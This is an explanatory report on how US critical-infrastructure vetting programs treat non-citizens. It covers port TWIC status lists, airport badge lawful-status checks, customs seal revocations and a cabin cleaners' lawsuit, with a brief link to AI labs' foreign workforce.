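# How US critical-infrastructure vetting programs treat non-citizen workers, and what that implies for AI labs

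## Immigration status and the four vetting programs

In the United States, millions of people who work outside the federal government must pass a background check before working unescorted in certain places. They include dockworkers in the secure areas of ports, baggage handlers with access to aircraft, technicians at nuclear power plants, and biologists who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Congress wrote the port, airport and pathogen checks into law within fifteen months of the attacks of September 11, 2001; the nuclear check is a decade older. Nobody designed the four programs together, and their rules for non-citizens differ, so the same person could pass one check and fail another.

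### The ladder of immigration statuses

Immigration law sorts people by how securely they may stay in the country. Citizens have the most secure status, whether they were citizens from birth or were naturalized, meaning they were granted nationality later in life. A few people, chiefly from American Samoa, are US nationals but not citizens. Anyone who is neither a citizen nor a national is an "alien" under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the statute that defines immigration law's terms, and a "non-citizen" in everyday language.

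Lawful permanent residents, or green-card holders, have the most secure position of any non-citizens. They may live in the US indefinitely and take any job. However, the statute defines "permanent" as a lasting relationship that the government or the individual may still end in accordance with law. A green-card holder who stays abroad for more than 180 consecutive days may also have to seek admission again on return.

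Refugees and asylees may also take any job, according to the eCFR's *Classes of aliens authorized to accept employment* (July 2026 text), the federal regulation on who may work. The government admits refugees from abroad and grants asylum to people who have already reached the country, in both cases because they face persecution at home.

Visa holders have a less secure status because the government admits them temporarily and for a stated purpose. The law calls them nonimmigrants. Some may not work at all (Social Security Administration, 2026), and most who may work are tied to the employer that sponsored them. Five visa categories matter most to employers of engineers and scientists.

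| Visa | Who holds it | What work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Workers in a "specialty occupation", usually one that calls for a degree | Work for the sponsoring employer; the holder may move once a new employer files a qualifying petition |
| O-1 | People of extraordinary ability who have won sustained national or international acclaim | Work for the sponsoring employer only |
| L-1 | Managers, executives and specialists who have already worked for the company or an affiliate for a continuous year | Work for the sponsoring company only |
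| TN | Professionals from Canada and Mexico, under the three countries' trade agreement | Professional work for a specific employer |
| F-1 | Students at US institutions | Practical training during the degree; up to 12 months after it, and 24 more for graduates in science and engineering |

People with work authorization but no lasting status are at the bottom. Some hold temporary protected status, which the government gives to nationals of countries affected by war or disaster and can later end. Others are asylum applicants, who may apply for permission to work once their case has been pending for 150 days. People with a pending green-card application can also get work permission, although many of them already hold a visa that lets them work.

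Non-citizens with broad permission to work do not necessarily have a secure right to stay in the US. Someone with temporary protected status may work for any US employer, while an O-1 researcher may work for only one. An employer that confirms a new hire's right to work therefore learns little about how secure that person's stay is.

Expiry dates can also mislead, because a badge office that went by the printed date alone would turn away people who are working lawfully. Green card holders have to renew an expired card but keep the right to work, as do asylees whose work documents expire. An H-1B, L-1, O-1 or TN worker whose status has run out may keep working for the same employer for up to 240 days if the employer requested an extension in time.

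Green cards became harder for visa holders to get in 2026. In May, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides green-card applications, announced that it should let people obtain one from inside the country only in extraordinary circumstances. Visa holders must now generally expect to apply through a consulate abroad (Luna 2026, *Temporary visa holders may have to leave the US to apply*). Those whose applications are already pending in the US take a risk if they travel abroad, because border officers decide on arrival whether to readmit them, and even an advance travel permit does not guarantee re-entry (Rahman 2026, *Green Card Update*). Extensions may also become less predictable, because USCIS wants to scrap a regulation that directs it to defer to its own earlier approvals when an employer seeks to extend a worker's stay (Law360, *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa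 Extension Petitions*). These changes matter for vetting because a rule that favors green-card holders helps fewer workers when green cards are harder to get.

### Birthplace, nationality, status and residence

Suppose an engineer was born in Iran, later became a Canadian citizen, and now lives in Seattle on a TN visa. Her birthplace is Iran. Her nationality, which in US law means permanent allegiance to a state, is Canadian. She may still be an Iranian national too, because each country's own law determines who its nationals are. Her immigration status is visa holder. Her residence is Seattle, because the statute defines residence as the place where a person actually lives, regardless of her intentions.

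People often confuse these categories, partly because the terms are confusing. "Permanent resident" is an immigration status, so an H-1B worker who has lived in Texas for twelve years is a resident of Texas but not a permanent resident of the United States. "Foreign-born" includes naturalized citizens, who have the same right to live and work in the country as their native-born colleagues. If the engineer in Seattle naturalizes, she will no longer be a non-citizen but will still be counted as foreign-born.

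A vetting rule can be based on any of the four facts, and the choice determines whom it excludes. A bar on people born in Iran would exclude the engineer for life. A bar on Iranian nationals might exclude her, depending on how the agency treats a second nationality. A rule based on immigration status would treat her like any other Canadian on a TN visa.

*Applicant information required for TWIC security threat assessment*, the eCFR regulation behind the port workers' application, lists country of birth, immigration status and home address as separate required items. Naturalized citizens must give the date of their naturalization, and visa holders must give the type, number and expiry date of their visa. The list has no separate entry for foreign nationality.

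Being born abroad can delay vetting even where no rule makes birthplace a ground for refusal. According to a Seattle-Tacoma airport manager cited in AviationPros' *How to Acquire a SIDA Badge*, the background check there takes two to four days on average, but foreign-born applicants typically wait two to three weeks longer. She did not distinguish between citizens and non-citizens. On the port application, US citizens born abroad may choose to provide a passport number or a consular birth record to speed up their case, which suggests a similar delay.

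### Four programs, four kinds of harm

Workers at ports and on ships need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) to enter secure areas without an escort. Dockworkers, vessel pilots, licensed mariners and towing crews all need the card. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) vets applicants and issues the card, and the Coast Guard inspects ports for compliance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted more than 2 million cardholders in August 2025. A 2026 guide on the website of the American Waterways Operators, a trade association, gives a figure of about 2.6 million active cards.

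Congress aimed TWIC at terrorism. Under the U.S. Code's *Transportation worker identification credentials*, officials search criminal records, immigration databases and national-security files to decide whether an applicant poses a terrorism security risk. The list of permanently disqualifying crimes begins with espionage, sedition, treason and terrorism. The statute is less strict about ordinary dishonesty, and it expressly excludes welfare fraud and bad checks from the disqualifying crimes. TSA's public page on the card, *TWIC*, lists "immigrants in certain immigration categories" among those eligible. That wording is loose, because the application has a line for visa numbers and visa holders are not immigrants in the statutory sense.

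Airport workers who go beyond the passenger checkpoint or onto the airfield need a badge, often called a SIDA badge after the "security identification display area" where they must wear it. TSA runs a security threat assessment, which checks the worker against terrorism, immigration and criminal records. The airport confirms identity and work authorization, takes fingerprints and issues the badge. Soon after September 11, Congress required the fingerprint check, which covers the previous ten years. In October 2019 TSA put the number of aviation workers at US airports at about 1.8 million, a figure GAO cites in its work on insider threats.

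In aviation, an insider threat is a worker who uses legitimate access to do harm. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, gives two examples. In August 2018 a ground services agent took a small aircraft, which then crashed, and in July 2019 prosecutors charged a mechanic with willfully trying to damage a plane. Cases like these are why vetting continues after the airport issues a badge. At Phoenix, the FBI's records service now reports new criminal events among badge holders almost as they happen.

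Nuclear power plants work differently, because the company that runs the plant does the vetting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the requirements, and each plant's operator must satisfy itself that everyone with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable. The same rule covers contractors and vendors. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*, the operator reviews a person's employment, education, credit, military and criminal history, interviews references, tests for drugs and alcohol, and arranges a psychological screening. Supervisors then watch for changes in behavior. The vetting is meant to prevent sabotage that releases radiation, along with anything that would interrupt the plant's normal operation. The commission issued the rule in 1991 and tightened it by order in 2002 and 2003. The vetting covers far more about each person than the port and airport checks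 do, as one would expect given how much damage a single insider could do.

The pathogen program protects materials instead of sites. Select agents are germs and toxins that federal law lists as a severe threat. It is a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for a "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive them. The FBI checks would-be users against the statute's categories of restricted person. Some categories apply regardless of citizenship, including people under indictment for a serious crime, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people dishonorably discharged from the military. Others concern non-citizens. Anyone in the country unlawfully is restricted, and so is a national of a country that the State Department has designated as a repeated supporter of terrorism, unless that national holds a green card.

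Congress added this offense in October 2001 to a chapter of criminal law it had created to implement the Biological Weapons Convention and guard against biological terrorism. The original act came with an assurance that it would not restrict peaceful research. The green-card exemption partly fits that assurance because it lets foreign scientists who have settled in the US keep working, but a doctoral student from a designated country without a green card gets no individual hearing on whether he is dangerous.

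### How a security clearance differs

The four programs mostly control physical access to places and materials, though TWIC also covers people with access to "security sensitive information," which need not be classified. The programs routinely admit many non-citizens. None of their approvals is a security clearance, which is the federal government's decision that a person may see classified information. Agencies generally grant clearances only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions.

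The port statute does link TWIC vetting to the security clearance system. If TSA finds an applicant ineligible and denies a waiver based on classified evidence, the administrative law judge who reviews the denial must hold a clearance and reads the evidence in private. The applicant can get only an unclassified summary. Applicants who already hold a clearance may say so on the TWIC form, which can speed up processing, but the card doesn't require one.

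An employer that required a security clearance to protect its own secrets would exclude almost all its non-citizen staff, including green-card holders. A check modeled on the port or airport programs would let many of them stay, but Congress designed those programs to prevent attacks on ships and aircraft, and their records searches may be poor at identifying people who would steal secrets.

The treatment of non-citizen workers matters for AI labs because much of their research workforce is foreign-born, and because anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that, for part of June 2026, barred all foreign nationals, including the AI company's own foreign employees, from two of its models. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration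 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions.

The four vetting programs are each selective about non-citizens in a different way. TSA accepts only listed immigration statuses for port workers and checks that airport workers have lawful status. Nuclear operators judge each worker individually, and the select-agent law bars nationals of designated countries. Separately, the national laboratories have their own bar, and under the export-licence rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California can count as exporting it to that employee's home country.

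## Port credentials and the list of accepted immigration statuses

TSA decides whether a non-citizen may hold a TWIC by checking the person's immigration status against a list in 49 CFR 1572.105. The same list applies to truck drivers who want a hazardous materials endorsement, the addition to a commercial license that lets them haul loads such as explosives. An applicant who is not a US national must fit one of eight descriptions. Under a companion section, anyone who fits none of them poses a "security threat," a label that also applies to convicted spies. The label sounds harsher than it is, because a student with a clean record can receive it just for holding the wrong kind of visa.

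TSA last changed the list in March 2008, and the section was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Credentialing and Security Threat Assessments*. A February notice from TSA (2026) replaced "non-U.S. citizen" with "alien" in other parts of the agency's regulations without changing any requirement.

### Who is on the list

| Paragraph | Who may apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Lawful permanent residents | None |
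| (a)(2) and (3) | Refugees and asylees | None |
| (a)(4) | Vocational students on M-1 visas | Enrollment at the US Merchant Marine Academy or a comparable state academy |
| (a)(5) | Citizens of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau | Admission under the Compact of Free Association, which lets them live and work in the US indefinitely |
| (a)(6) | Visa holders with unrestricted permission to work | No S-5 or S-6 informants, K-1 fiancés or K-2 children of fiancés |
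| (a)(7) | Visa holders with restricted permission to work | Only B-1 offshore workers, C-1/D ship's crew, H-1B, H-1B1, E-1, E-2, E-3, L-1, O-1 and TN, or a status that TSA judges comparable |
| (a)(8) | Commercial drivers with Canadian or Mexican licenses | Admission to the US to do business |

Paragraph (e) then shuts out anyone in removal proceedings or under an order of removal, which can include a green-card holder.

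The exceptions in paragraph (a)(6) exclude few people. At most 250 S-5 and S-6 visas a year go to informants on criminal and terrorist organizations, and TSA reasoned in its January 2007 rule that these informants have typically taken part in crime or terrorism themselves. Fiancés' status lasts only four months, so TSA thought they could work under escort until they had a longer-lasting status. Both groups may apply once they have green cards.

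The list includes four of the five visas that matter most to employers of engineers: H-1B, O-1, L-1 and TN. The fifth, F-1, does not appear in the regulation. TSA's *Required Identification Documentation*, the agency's guide for applicants, accepts F-1 students only if they attend a maritime academy that sponsors them. A recent engineering graduate on F-1 practical training therefore can't get a card, even though she can lawfully work. Once she changes to H-1B status she can apply, even if her job and record haven't changed. She might have qualified at an airport while still on F-1, because TSA checks for lawful status there.

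The list in TSA's guide is longer than the regulation's and has some odd results. A foreign researcher on a J-1 exchange visa can't get a card unless they are at a maritime academy, but their spouse, on a J-2 visa, can get one with permission to work. The list also includes the spouses of L-1 workers but not the spouses of H-1B workers, who hold H-4 visas. Religious workers now qualify with a sponsor, although TSA doubted in 2007 that they needed cards, since chaplains visiting a ship's crew would usually be with cardholders.

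The guide also lists the work-permit codes that TSA accepts, which cover refugees, asylees, people whose deportation the government has withheld, people with temporary protected status and certain relatives of people who gained legal status under earlier programs. The list omits the codes for pending asylum and green-card applications. An H-1B worker waiting for a green card still qualifies through her visa, but she appears to become ineligible if she lets her visa status lapse and works on the permit alone.

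### Why the list grew

The port list began as a stricter rule for truck drivers. The 2004 version, still online as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immigration status*, covered only the hazardous materials endorsement. It accepted citizens and permanent residents, as well as refugees, asylees and visa holders if they could show "unrestricted employment authorization." H-1B, L-1, O-1 and TN workers did not qualify because they may work only for their sponsor.

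In 2006 TSA proposed much the same standard for ports. Many commenters objected that the maritime industry had long relied on foreign specialists, such as those who maintain ships' engines, and that international shipping companies routinely moved staff into the US. TSA accepted that excluding these workers could harm port operations and the industry's finances, and its January 2007 rule added most of the restricted visas in paragraph (a)(7). TSA included ship's crew visas partly because Congress had just allowed some foreign stewards on large passenger ships to hold mariners' documents, which require a TWIC.

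TSA gave six criteria for choosing which statuses to accept:

- the wording of the statute
- how thoroughly it could vet the applicant, at the start and continuously afterwards
- how long the status lasted, and whether TSA could control the card once it ended
- any restrictions on the status
- the maritime jobs in which commenters said foreigners were common
- the checks that the State Department or another agency had already made

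The statute says TSA may not refuse a card to a non-citizen unless the person is inadmissible to the US, is removable from it, or "otherwise poses a terrorism security risk." Read plainly, that seems to protect most people who are in the country lawfully, including students. TSA argued that immigration status changes over time and is hard to track, so a five-year card for someone whose known status would end much sooner might be inconsistent with the statute. It also thought the statute ruled out cards for most visa holders who could not work at all. TSA interpreted its own power fairly generously, since an applicant whose visa will expire in two years is not removable today.

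The worry about five-year cards explains how restricted visas got onto the list. A sponsor knows when the sponsored job ends, so TSA could make the sponsor responsible for getting the card back. This let TSA accept workers whose tie to one employer had been a reason to refuse them under the 2004 standard, three years earlier. Workers with unrestricted permission to work have no sponsor, and TSA decided not to require their employers to return the cards, because those workers can leave a job and remain in the country lawfully.

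TSA and Coast Guard's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) Implementation in the Maritime Sector* (2007) added the B-1 visa for work on the outer continental shelf to the list of accepted statuses. About 4,000 seamen a year received this visa for jobs such as those on offshore rigs. The rule left out the H-2B visa for temporary workers, although some of the roughly 78,000 people who got one each year worked in ports. The H-2B visa also covers jobs outside the maritime sector, and the agencies thought a port employer would have little control over when the work ended and so would struggle to get the card back. They suggested that builders with many H-2B workers on a port project talk to the local Coast Guard commander about ways to do the work without cards.

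The September 2007 rule also let TSA accept any legal status "comparable" to the named ones, partly in case Congress created new visas. No change to the list would have been enough for the Northern Mariana Islands, where foreign workers didn't need US visas and so could not qualify for cards. The islands' 12 regulated port facilities stood to lose about half their workforce. The Coast Guard therefore changed its definition of a secure area so that these workers needed a card only outside the islands. In March 2008, a correction in the Federal Register (2008) made the final addition to the regulation, the E-2 investor visa, which TSA's explanation of the January 2007 rule had already included.

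### Business visitors who need a card

B-1 business visitors can also qualify if their work takes them into secure port areas, even when they are not going offshore. The regulation doesn't list them, but according to its guide, TSA accepts a B-1 visa that carries the words "TWIC Letter Received."

According to the immigration lawyer Hector Chichoni, a visitor gets that note by submitting a letter from the employer to a US consulate with the visa application. The letter describes the company and the worker, gives the location and length of the work, and explains why the worker must enter secure facilities. If the consulate grants the visa with the note, the visitor can apply for a card after arriving. The note doesn't create a new class of visa, and the holder may still use the visa for ordinary meetings or holidays. The card doesn't guarantee entry, because each facility decides whom to let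 in and can withdraw its permission. Canadians don't need the annotated visa and can show the employer's letter at enrollment instead, according to the *TWIC Immigration Reference Guide* (2011).

### An H-1B engineer from enrollment to surrender

Suppose an Indian engineer on an H-1B visa joins a company that repairs ship engines in Houston. At the enrollment center, she shows her passport, visa and I-94 arrival record. Her visa can be expired if her I-94 is still valid, because the visa permits travel to the border and the I-94 sets how long she may stay. Staff check that her status is on the list of accepted statuses, scan the documents into her record and take her fingerprints. A Canadian colleague in the same status would need only the I-94 and a passport or similar card.

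TSA then checks her information against federal databases. To confirm her immigration status, it may use her I-94 number, her Social Security number or, if she has one, her alien registration number. It also searches criminal records, terrorist watchlists and international databases such as Interpol's. If it finds nothing disqualifying, TSA approves the card.

The card is generally valid for five years, but USCIS normally approves H-1B status for at most three years at a time. In 2007 TSA's system could not vary the expiry date printed on cards, so every card showed a five-year expiry. TSA held that a restricted visa holder's card expires when the visa or the job ends, whichever comes first, so the printed date could be years too late.

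If the engineer's status expires, she must give the card to her employer, who must send it to TSA. If she resigns or the employer dismisses her, the employer must notify TSA within five business days and return the card if possible. These duties apply only to the restricted visas in paragraph (a)(7), so they would end if she got a green card.

The rule does not fit well with the rest of immigration law. Section 1572.105 does not provide for the 240 days that an H-1B worker may keep working while an extension is pending, so it is unclear whether she may keep her card during that time. If she changes employers, she would presumably have to enroll again, because TSA says her card expires when the old job ends.

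Much therefore depends on employers returning cards, because TSA admitted in 2007 that it was generally "not in a position to perpetually vet" immigration status. Vetting has since improved, and GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026) describes near real-time monitoring of cardholders' eligibility, but the reasons it gives for canceling cards are disqualifying offenses and loss or theft, not changes in immigration status. A canceled card may also still get someone through a gate. GAO found that only facilities required to have electronic readers, currently just cruise ship terminals, must check TSA's list of canceled cards. As of May 2026, Coast Guard inspectors had no working readers and were checking cards by eye. GAO was concerned with revoked cards in general, but the weakness matters especially for restricted visa holders, whose cards can look valid long after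 their right to hold them has ended.

### Appeals and waivers

When TSA finds a problem, it sends the applicant a preliminary determination of ineligibility that gives the reason and explains how to respond. Applicants file an appeal to argue that TSA made a mistake, or request a waiver to ask for the card even though the finding is correct.

Applicants can appeal a finding about immigration status. An appeal can help someone whose recent visa extension or naturalization hasn't reached the databases TSA searched, but not someone whose status isn't on the accepted list. Most people in the second group can't get a waiver either, because the 2007 rule opened waivers on immigration grounds only to people with temporary protected status. TSA reasoned that they may live in the US for a decade or more, long enough to build a record it can examine. It said it would weigh that record along with references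 from employers, teachers and clergy.

TSA is more flexible about crime than about immigration status. Applicants may request a waiver for any disqualifying conviction except espionage, sedition, treason or terrorism. A US citizen convicted of murder can therefore seek a waiver that is unavailable to an F-1 engineer with no criminal record. A felony conviction for an immigration violation also disqualifies an applicant, whatever her present status, until seven years after the conviction or five years after her release from prison, whichever is later, although she can ask TSA for a waiver.

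People with temporary protected status are now in a less secure position. TSA's guide now lists their work permits among the accepted documents without mentioning a waiver, but law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Certain B-1 Visa Holders Can Obtain TWIC for Port Access*, says they need one. Either way, the card depends on a status that the government can end for a whole country at once. By August 2026 it had done so for Haiti, Syria and Yemen, according to *Immigration Updates*, a page for members of UFCW, the food and commercial workers' union. A port worker from one of those countries who had no other status would no longer qualify.

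TSA does not appear to publish regular figures on how many applicants it refuses on immigration grounds, so it is hard to tell whether the list leads to many refusals or mostly deters people from applying.

### No bar by nationality

Section 1572.105 does not bar applicants of any nationality. Nationality matters only where it helps an applicant qualify. Citizens of the three Compact states have their own paragraph, and some of the accepted visas are reserved for particular nationalities: E-3 for Australians, H-1B1 for Chileans and Singaporeans, and TN for Canadians and Mexicans. An Iranian or Chinese engineer with an H-1B visa or a green card meets the immigration standard on the same terms as a British one.

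TSA can still refuse an individual because of a serious foreign conviction or information in watchlists, Interpol's records or other databases. Nationality may also have mattered earlier, when the applicant sought a visa. TSA relies partly on the State Department's visa checks, and a person who can't get a visa usually has no immigration status to show.

In 2006, some American workers also complained that the rule would hold citizens to a higher standard than people from abroad, because TSA often cannot see foreign criminal records. TSA agreed that this was a legitimate security concern but would not refuse non-citizens for that reason alone, since US citizens may also have been born abroad or spent long periods there.

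## Airport badges and the check of lawful status

A non-citizen who wants an airport badge needs lawful status and permission to work in the US. TSA does not apply the port program's list of accepted statuses to airport workers.

Airports check permission to work and TSA checks lawful status, so either can clear a person whom the other refuses. A tourist has lawful status but may not take a job. Someone who overstayed a visa and then applied for asylum may get a work permit while the claim is pending, although the application does not itself give them lawful status.

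### From sponsor to badge

An employer with business at the airport, such as an airline, a baggage contractor or a restaurant, must sponsor each applicant for a badge. The applicant then takes identity and work documents to the airport's badging office, which collects the details TSA needs. For non-citizens, these include citizenship, passport number and country of issue, and either an alien registration number or an I-94 arrival record number, according to TSA's *Security Threat Assessment for Airport Badge and Credential Holders* (2008).

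The airport sends the worker's fingerprints through a contractor to TSA, which forwards them to the FBI. The FBI's results come back the same way, and the airport or airline, not TSA, decides whether the worker's record includes a disqualifying crime.

TSA checks every airport badge holder's name and other details against terrorism, immigration and law-enforcement databases, and repeats the checks while the badge is valid. This includes people whose badges don't open the secure areas. Since 2008 TSA has also sent workers' fingerprints to a Homeland Security database for repeated comparison with immigration records. Applicants at Phoenix must acknowledge a TSA notice saying that anyone seeking a Security Identification Display Area (SIDA) badge must give a Social Security number or be refused.

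TSA introduced the threat assessment in 2004 without an immigration check. TSA's *Security Threat Assessment for SIDA and Sterile Area Workers* (2005) announced the check in August 2005, on the grounds that some workers might be open to coercion because of their immigration status. Presumably TSA had in mind a baggage handler without papers, whom a criminal could threaten to report. The argument is much weaker for someone with temporary protected status or a pending asylum claim, because the government already knows about them.

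In 2005 TSA told workers who disputed their immigration result to contact Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. A lawful worker whose record contained an error might well have hesitated to do that. TSA later handled such cases by asking the applicant in writing for proof of status and allowing an appeal.

### What the inspector general found

In 2015 the Homeland Security inspector general audited the vetting of aviation workers. Inspector General Roth reported the main results to Congress in *Securing Our Skies* (2016). Since 2004 TSA had sent badge applicants nearly 29,000 inquiries about their lawful status. It eventually refused more than 4,800 applicants because they had not proved lawful status, even after appeal. Airports had already cleared all of these applicants as authorized to work.

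About one inquiry in six therefore ended in a refusal. Most of the other applicants had presumably been lawful all along and had to send in papers to show it, although some may have given up or found other work. The 4,800 refusals are hard to interpret because Roth did not separate them by cause. Some probably involved false documents that a badging clerk had accepted. Others may have involved people with valid work permits whose status did not satisfy TSA, in which case the airport had made no mistake. Applicants who did not prove lawful status were also not necessarily in the country unlawfully.

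Between 2003 and the audit, TSA told airports to deny or revoke 58 badges because of the terrorism check. It refused more than 80 times as many people over lawful status. Measured by refusals, the threat assessment worked mainly as an immigration check, though nobody knows how many people with terrorist links it deterred from applying.

Roth described weaknesses at each stage of the process.

| Check | Who made it | Weakness at the time of the audit |
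|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | The airport, from the applicant's documents | TSA inspectors reviewed as few as 1% of applications at larger airports, and usually saw photocopies |
| Criminal record | The FBI searched; the airport or airline decided | After issuing a badge, airports relied on workers to report their own crimes |
| Links to terrorism | TSA, repeated with every watchlist update | TSA could not see some categories of record, and missed 73 badge holders who were in them |
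| Lawful status | TSA, from immigration databases | Many records lacked the numbers that identify a non-citizen |

The 73 badge holders sound alarming, but TSA later reviewed them and concluded that none was a threat to transportation.

The missing numbers mattered more for non-citizens. About 75,000 records of active badge holders listed a foreign citizenship but no passport number, and more than 14,000 of those had no alien registration number either. Social Security numbers were also missing from 87,000 records, which included both citizens and non-citizens. Searching an immigration database by name and date of birth alone will confuse some people with others, and foreign names probably make this worse because clerks may spell them in several ways. In 2018 Congress required applicants for SIDA badges to supply a Social Security number.

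Auditors also found that airports issued badges without considering when a worker's authorization to work would end. Airports rechecked authorization only at badge renewal, every two years, so a worker whose authorization lapsed a month after she got her badge could have kept using the badge for nearly two years. This is surprising because in 2008 TSA had described its immigration checks as recurring. By December 2015, TSA had told airports to deactivate badges promptly when a worker's authorization ends. Three other fixes were still unfinished in February 2016: a trial of automatic FBI updates on badge holders' criminal records, checks for incomplete or inaccurate data, and an analysis of airports' weaknesses in determining applicants' lawful status.

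In his next review of airport badges, the inspector general looked at lost and stolen badges and tested controls at 24 of the largest airports. His office does not appear to have published new figures on lawful-status refusals since, so the best available figures are more than ten years old, and nobody outside TSA can tell whether the refusal rate has risen or fallen.

### Screeners must be citizens or nationals

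Congress set a much stricter rule for the people who search passengers and bags. Until 2001 they worked for private contractors hired by the airlines, and many were not citizens, particularly in California. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Congress passed two months after September 11, made screening a federal job and required every screener to be a US citizen. A year later, in the Homeland Security Act, Congress extended eligibility to US nationals, which made people from American Samoa eligible.

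The rule is the same today. A green-card holder can't be a screener, no matter how long she has lived in the US, and no waiver is available. Screeners at San Francisco and some other airports still work for private companies, but they have to meet the same standard as TSA's own screeners.

A green-card holder may load suitcases into an aircraft's hold without an escort, but she may not screen the same suitcases by X-ray. Security doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because a corrupt baggage handler could put a weapon on board just as a corrupt screener could let one through. Part of the explanation is probably that screeners became federal employees, and the federal government has long reserved most of its jobs for citizens and nationals. Non-citizen screeners soon challenged the citizenship requirement as unconstitutional.

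### The customs seal

Workers in the parts of an airport that handle international flights need a second permission, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) seal on their airport badge. The seal covers the halls where officers process arriving passengers and baggage, and the ramp where international flights unload. Cabin cleaners and many wheelchair attendants need it.

The dispute over these seals is now in court. Much of what is public about it comes from the complaint that the Service Employees International Union (SEIU, 2026) filed in March. The complaint gives only one side's account, but it attaches two CBP memos and cites the regulations closely.

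The Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, created the seal in September 1986 after terrorist incidents at foreign airports. The employer applies for the worker, explains why the worker needs access, and confirms that it has done a background check. CBP's local port director may also ask for fingerprints, a photograph, or proof of "citizenship or authorized residency." A seal lasts two years, and the worker can then reapply.

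For the first 16 years, a worker facing revocation could demand a hearing before losing the seal, and could bring a lawyer and question witnesses. In July 2002 the Customs Service rewrote the rules to let port directors revoke a seal at once in an emergency, with a hearing only on appeal and only if the worker raised a genuine dispute about a relevant fact. It also made any violation of immigration law a ground for refusing a seal, and an arrest or charge for such a violation a ground for revoking one immediately.

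These powers were broad, but SEIU says that for more than two decades customs officials did not use them fully. A valid work permit was enough to prove authorized residency, and people with temporary protected status or pending asylum claims got and renewed seals.

### What CBP changed in 2025

Around January 30, 2025, CBP told employers at Orlando's airport that a work permit would no longer be enough. Revocations began in February. In May, a memo to employers at New York's Kennedy airport listed the people CBP now regarded as having "authorized residency," and San Francisco employers received a similar list in November. Neither CBP's regulations nor the immigration statute defines the phrase.

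Under the Kennedy memo, as SEIU describes it, CBP accepts:

- citizens and green-card holders
- refugees and people granted asylum
- citizens of the Compact of Free Association states
- certain temporary workers
- recipients of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), people brought to the US as children whose deportation the government has put off
- some victims of trafficking, domestic abuse and other crimes, and some relatives of green-card holders

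The list does not include people with temporary protected status, asylum applicants, or people waiting for a green card who have no other accepted status. CBP had in effect replaced a work-permit test with a list of statuses, much as TSA has at ports. CBP made the change through memos to employers, whereas TSA proposed its port list publicly and then expanded it after employers objected.

A Homeland Security spokesperson defended the policy in *Union Suit Claims Trump-Airport Security Rule Ousted Immigrant Workers* (Lucas, 2026), saying that CBP had read authorized residency to mean "legally living in the United States." The spokesperson said the policy ensures that only people lawfully present get government credentials and unescorted access. CBP told one worker, in a letter quoted in Axios' *32BJ, airport workers sue Trump admin. for revoking security clearances*, that his permit allowed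 him to work but did not confer authorized residency.

This explanation has some merit, since the regulation refers to residency rather than employment, and an asylum applicant's work permit mostly shows that her claim has been pending for a while. But it doesn't fit the list very well. The government is not allowed to deport people with temporary protected status while that status lasts, so it is hard to see how they are not living in the US legally. CBP accepts DACA recipients, who have a weaker claim to legal residence, since the government has long maintained that deferring someone's deportation does not give them lawful status. CBP has not publicly given a security reason for preferring one group to the other.

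### Four cabin cleaners in Boston

The four individual plaintiffs all cleaned aircraft cabins at Boston's Logan Airport. Raquel Molina, who is 65 and has had temporary protected status as a Salvadoran since about 2004, had worked there for 27 years. CBP revoked her seal in June 2025. It wrote that she lacked authorized residency and therefore posed an "unacceptable risk" to, among other things, public health, national security and aviation safety. CBP denied her appeal in August.

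Saint Paul Paul, a Haitian with protected status and a pending asylum claim, found out when his badge stopped working. He told WBUR that he thought there had been a mistake (*Former Logan Airport workers who lost jobs over immigration status sue Trump administration*, 2026). He too appealed and lost. As with the port card, an appeal is of little use to workers who don't dispute what the agency says their status is.

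Ana Lemus has had protected status since 1999 and is applying for a green card through her US-citizen children. She says CBP never wrote to her. Her employer, an airline contractor, dismissed her in a letter that wrongly said the government had revoked her employment authorization. Her work permit runs until April 2030. The contractor seems to have had no complaint about her, because it promised to take her back with her seniority intact once her residency was authorized.

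CBP gave a different reason to Daysi Rocha-Cruz, a 27-year-old asylum applicant from Nicaragua. In a letter, it accused her of violating immigration law and said that she had entered the country at an undesignated time and place, lacked lawful status and was in removal proceedings, according to WBUR's *Logan Airport is losing immigrant workers as Trump administration changes the rules* (2025). SEIU says that she presented herself at an official border crossing in July 2022, waited in Mexico as instructed, and entered that October with the government's permission. If so, the accusation about how she entered looks mistaken, but the removal proceedings alone would have been enough to keep her from getting a port card.

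She works at Logan again, in a food-service job that doesn't require a customs seal. SEIU points out that a worker who loses the seal may still qualify for a SIDA badge that opens many of the same areas. TSA has checked lawful status since 2005, so the union overstates its case when it says that aviation rules ignore immigration. Still, CBP puts its seal on an airport badge, so all four cleaners had presumably passed TSA's assessment, even though CBP, which is in the same department, reached a different conclusion about them.

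In SEIU's account, CBP accused none of the four of doing anything wrong at work, and their immigration status had not changed in the months before they lost their seals. The letters to Molina and Paul called them a risk, but CBP based that conclusion entirely on their category. A worker whose access depends on this kind of status can lose that access if the government ends the status or an agency stops accepting it, even if she has a long clean record and no one has learned anything new about her.

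### How many workers, and where the case stands

SEIU says that CBP has forced at least 80 people out of their jobs at Logan since April 2025. Its local, 32BJ, represents roughly 1,700 Logan workers, so if all of them were in that group, nearly 5% of it lost their jobs. It is unclear whom the figure covers. The union's count was already about 80 in August 2025, but that count included people who had lost their jobs through other immigration measures, such as the end of a humanitarian program for Cubans, Haitians, Nicaraguans and Venezuelans. Bloomberg Law's *Immigrant Airport Workers Sue Over Denied Access Clearances* (2026) gave 80 as a national total, whereas the complaint applies it to Logan alone.

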